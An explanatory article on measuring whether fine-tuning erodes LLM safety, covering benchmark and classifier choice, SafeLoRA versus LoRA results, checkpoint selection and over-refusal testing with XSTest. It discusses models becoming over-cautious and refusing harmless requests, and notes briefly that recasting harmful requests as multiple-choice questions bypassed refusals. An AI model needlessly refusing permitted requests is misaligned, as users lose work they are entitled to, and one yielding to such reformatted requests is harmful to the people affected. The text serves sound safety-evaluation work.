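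The choice of test set can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compiled 1,840 unsafe requests from several public sources and fine-tuned four models on harmless data. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on 500 clearly harmful requests from BeaverTails. The choice of classifier can also change the result. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca, between the first and last pass the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 marked as harmful fell, but the share that another classifier marked as complying with the request rose.

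A provider can hold plain requests in reserve and rewrite them as tests in the customer's format when the file arrives. These requests must differ from any it rewrites as anchors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest adapting safety tests to the task's format, and cite research in which posing harmful requests as multiple-choice questions bypassed refusals.

They tested only in English and warn that fine-tuning may affect safety differently in other languages. A provider with customers in many countries needs tests in at least the languages of those customers' files. It also needs a classifier that works in those languages, or people who can check the answers.

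Finally, the test data should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to catch excessive refusals. XSTest has 250 such requests, along with 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe ones, so their results don't show whether any model became over-cautious. The provider should also run the harmless requests on the original model, which may already refuse many of them. If the provider uses some harmless requests as anchors, it needs others for testing.

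### Comparing models that have learned equally well

A defence can also achieve a low harmful score by preventing the model from learning, which can make the score misleading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues show this with SafeLoRA, which needs the same two sets of weights as AsFT. After LoRA training, SafeLoRA projects some of the weight changes onto directions derived from the difference between the aligned and unaligned models.

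They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, under four training settings. They reported the most accurate checkpoint for ordinary LoRA, and both the safest and the most accurate for SafeLoRA. The table shows task accuracy followed by the harmful score for Llama 3.1 8B, both in percent.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
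| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 45.94 / 5.11 | 68.46 / 6.93 | 49.73 / 2.50 | 67.78 / 3.18 |
| Science problems with reasoning | 48.07 / 5.11 | 74.07 / 3.62 | 67.73 / 3.29 | 69.93 / 6.72 |
| Multiple-choice school science | 76.35 / 5.11 | 85.60 / 6.51 | 82.78 / 1.75 | 85.60 / 5.17 |
| Yes/no questions about a text | 72.00 / 5.11 | 90.81 / 7.78 | 90.44 / 7.11 | 90.69 / 10.02 |

On GSM8K, SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint had a harmful score of 2.50%, compared with 6.93% for LoRA. But its accuracy rose by only 3.8 points, about a sixth of LoRA's gain, which is too little to be useful to a customer. SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy was within a point of LoRA's and its harmful score was 3.18%, so SafeLoRA did help on this task.

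The benefit was much smaller or absent on the other tasks. On multiple-choice science, SafeLoRA's advantage shrank from 4.76 points to 1.34 when both models had the same accuracy. On the remaining two tasks, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint gave more harmful answers than LoRA did.

Choosing the checkpoint that scores safest also exaggerates its safety. The lowest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the checkpoint would probably score higher on a new set of requests. A provider should choose the checkpoint on one set of requests and report its score on another.

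The same problem arises with anchors when the penalty weight is large. To compare two anchor sets fairly, a provider can first choose a minimum task accuracy, then try several penalty weights for each set and, among the models that reach the minimum, compare the safest one from each set.

Equal task accuracy is not enough if the model can no longer answer in sentences. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 4B often answered safety requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, and the harmful score reached 48.74%. With SafeLoRA the score was between 4.48% and 5.75%, but some of that apparent improvement may come from more coherent answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under another language model, alongside safety. If perplexity is high, a provider should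 read some of the answers before trusting the harmful score.
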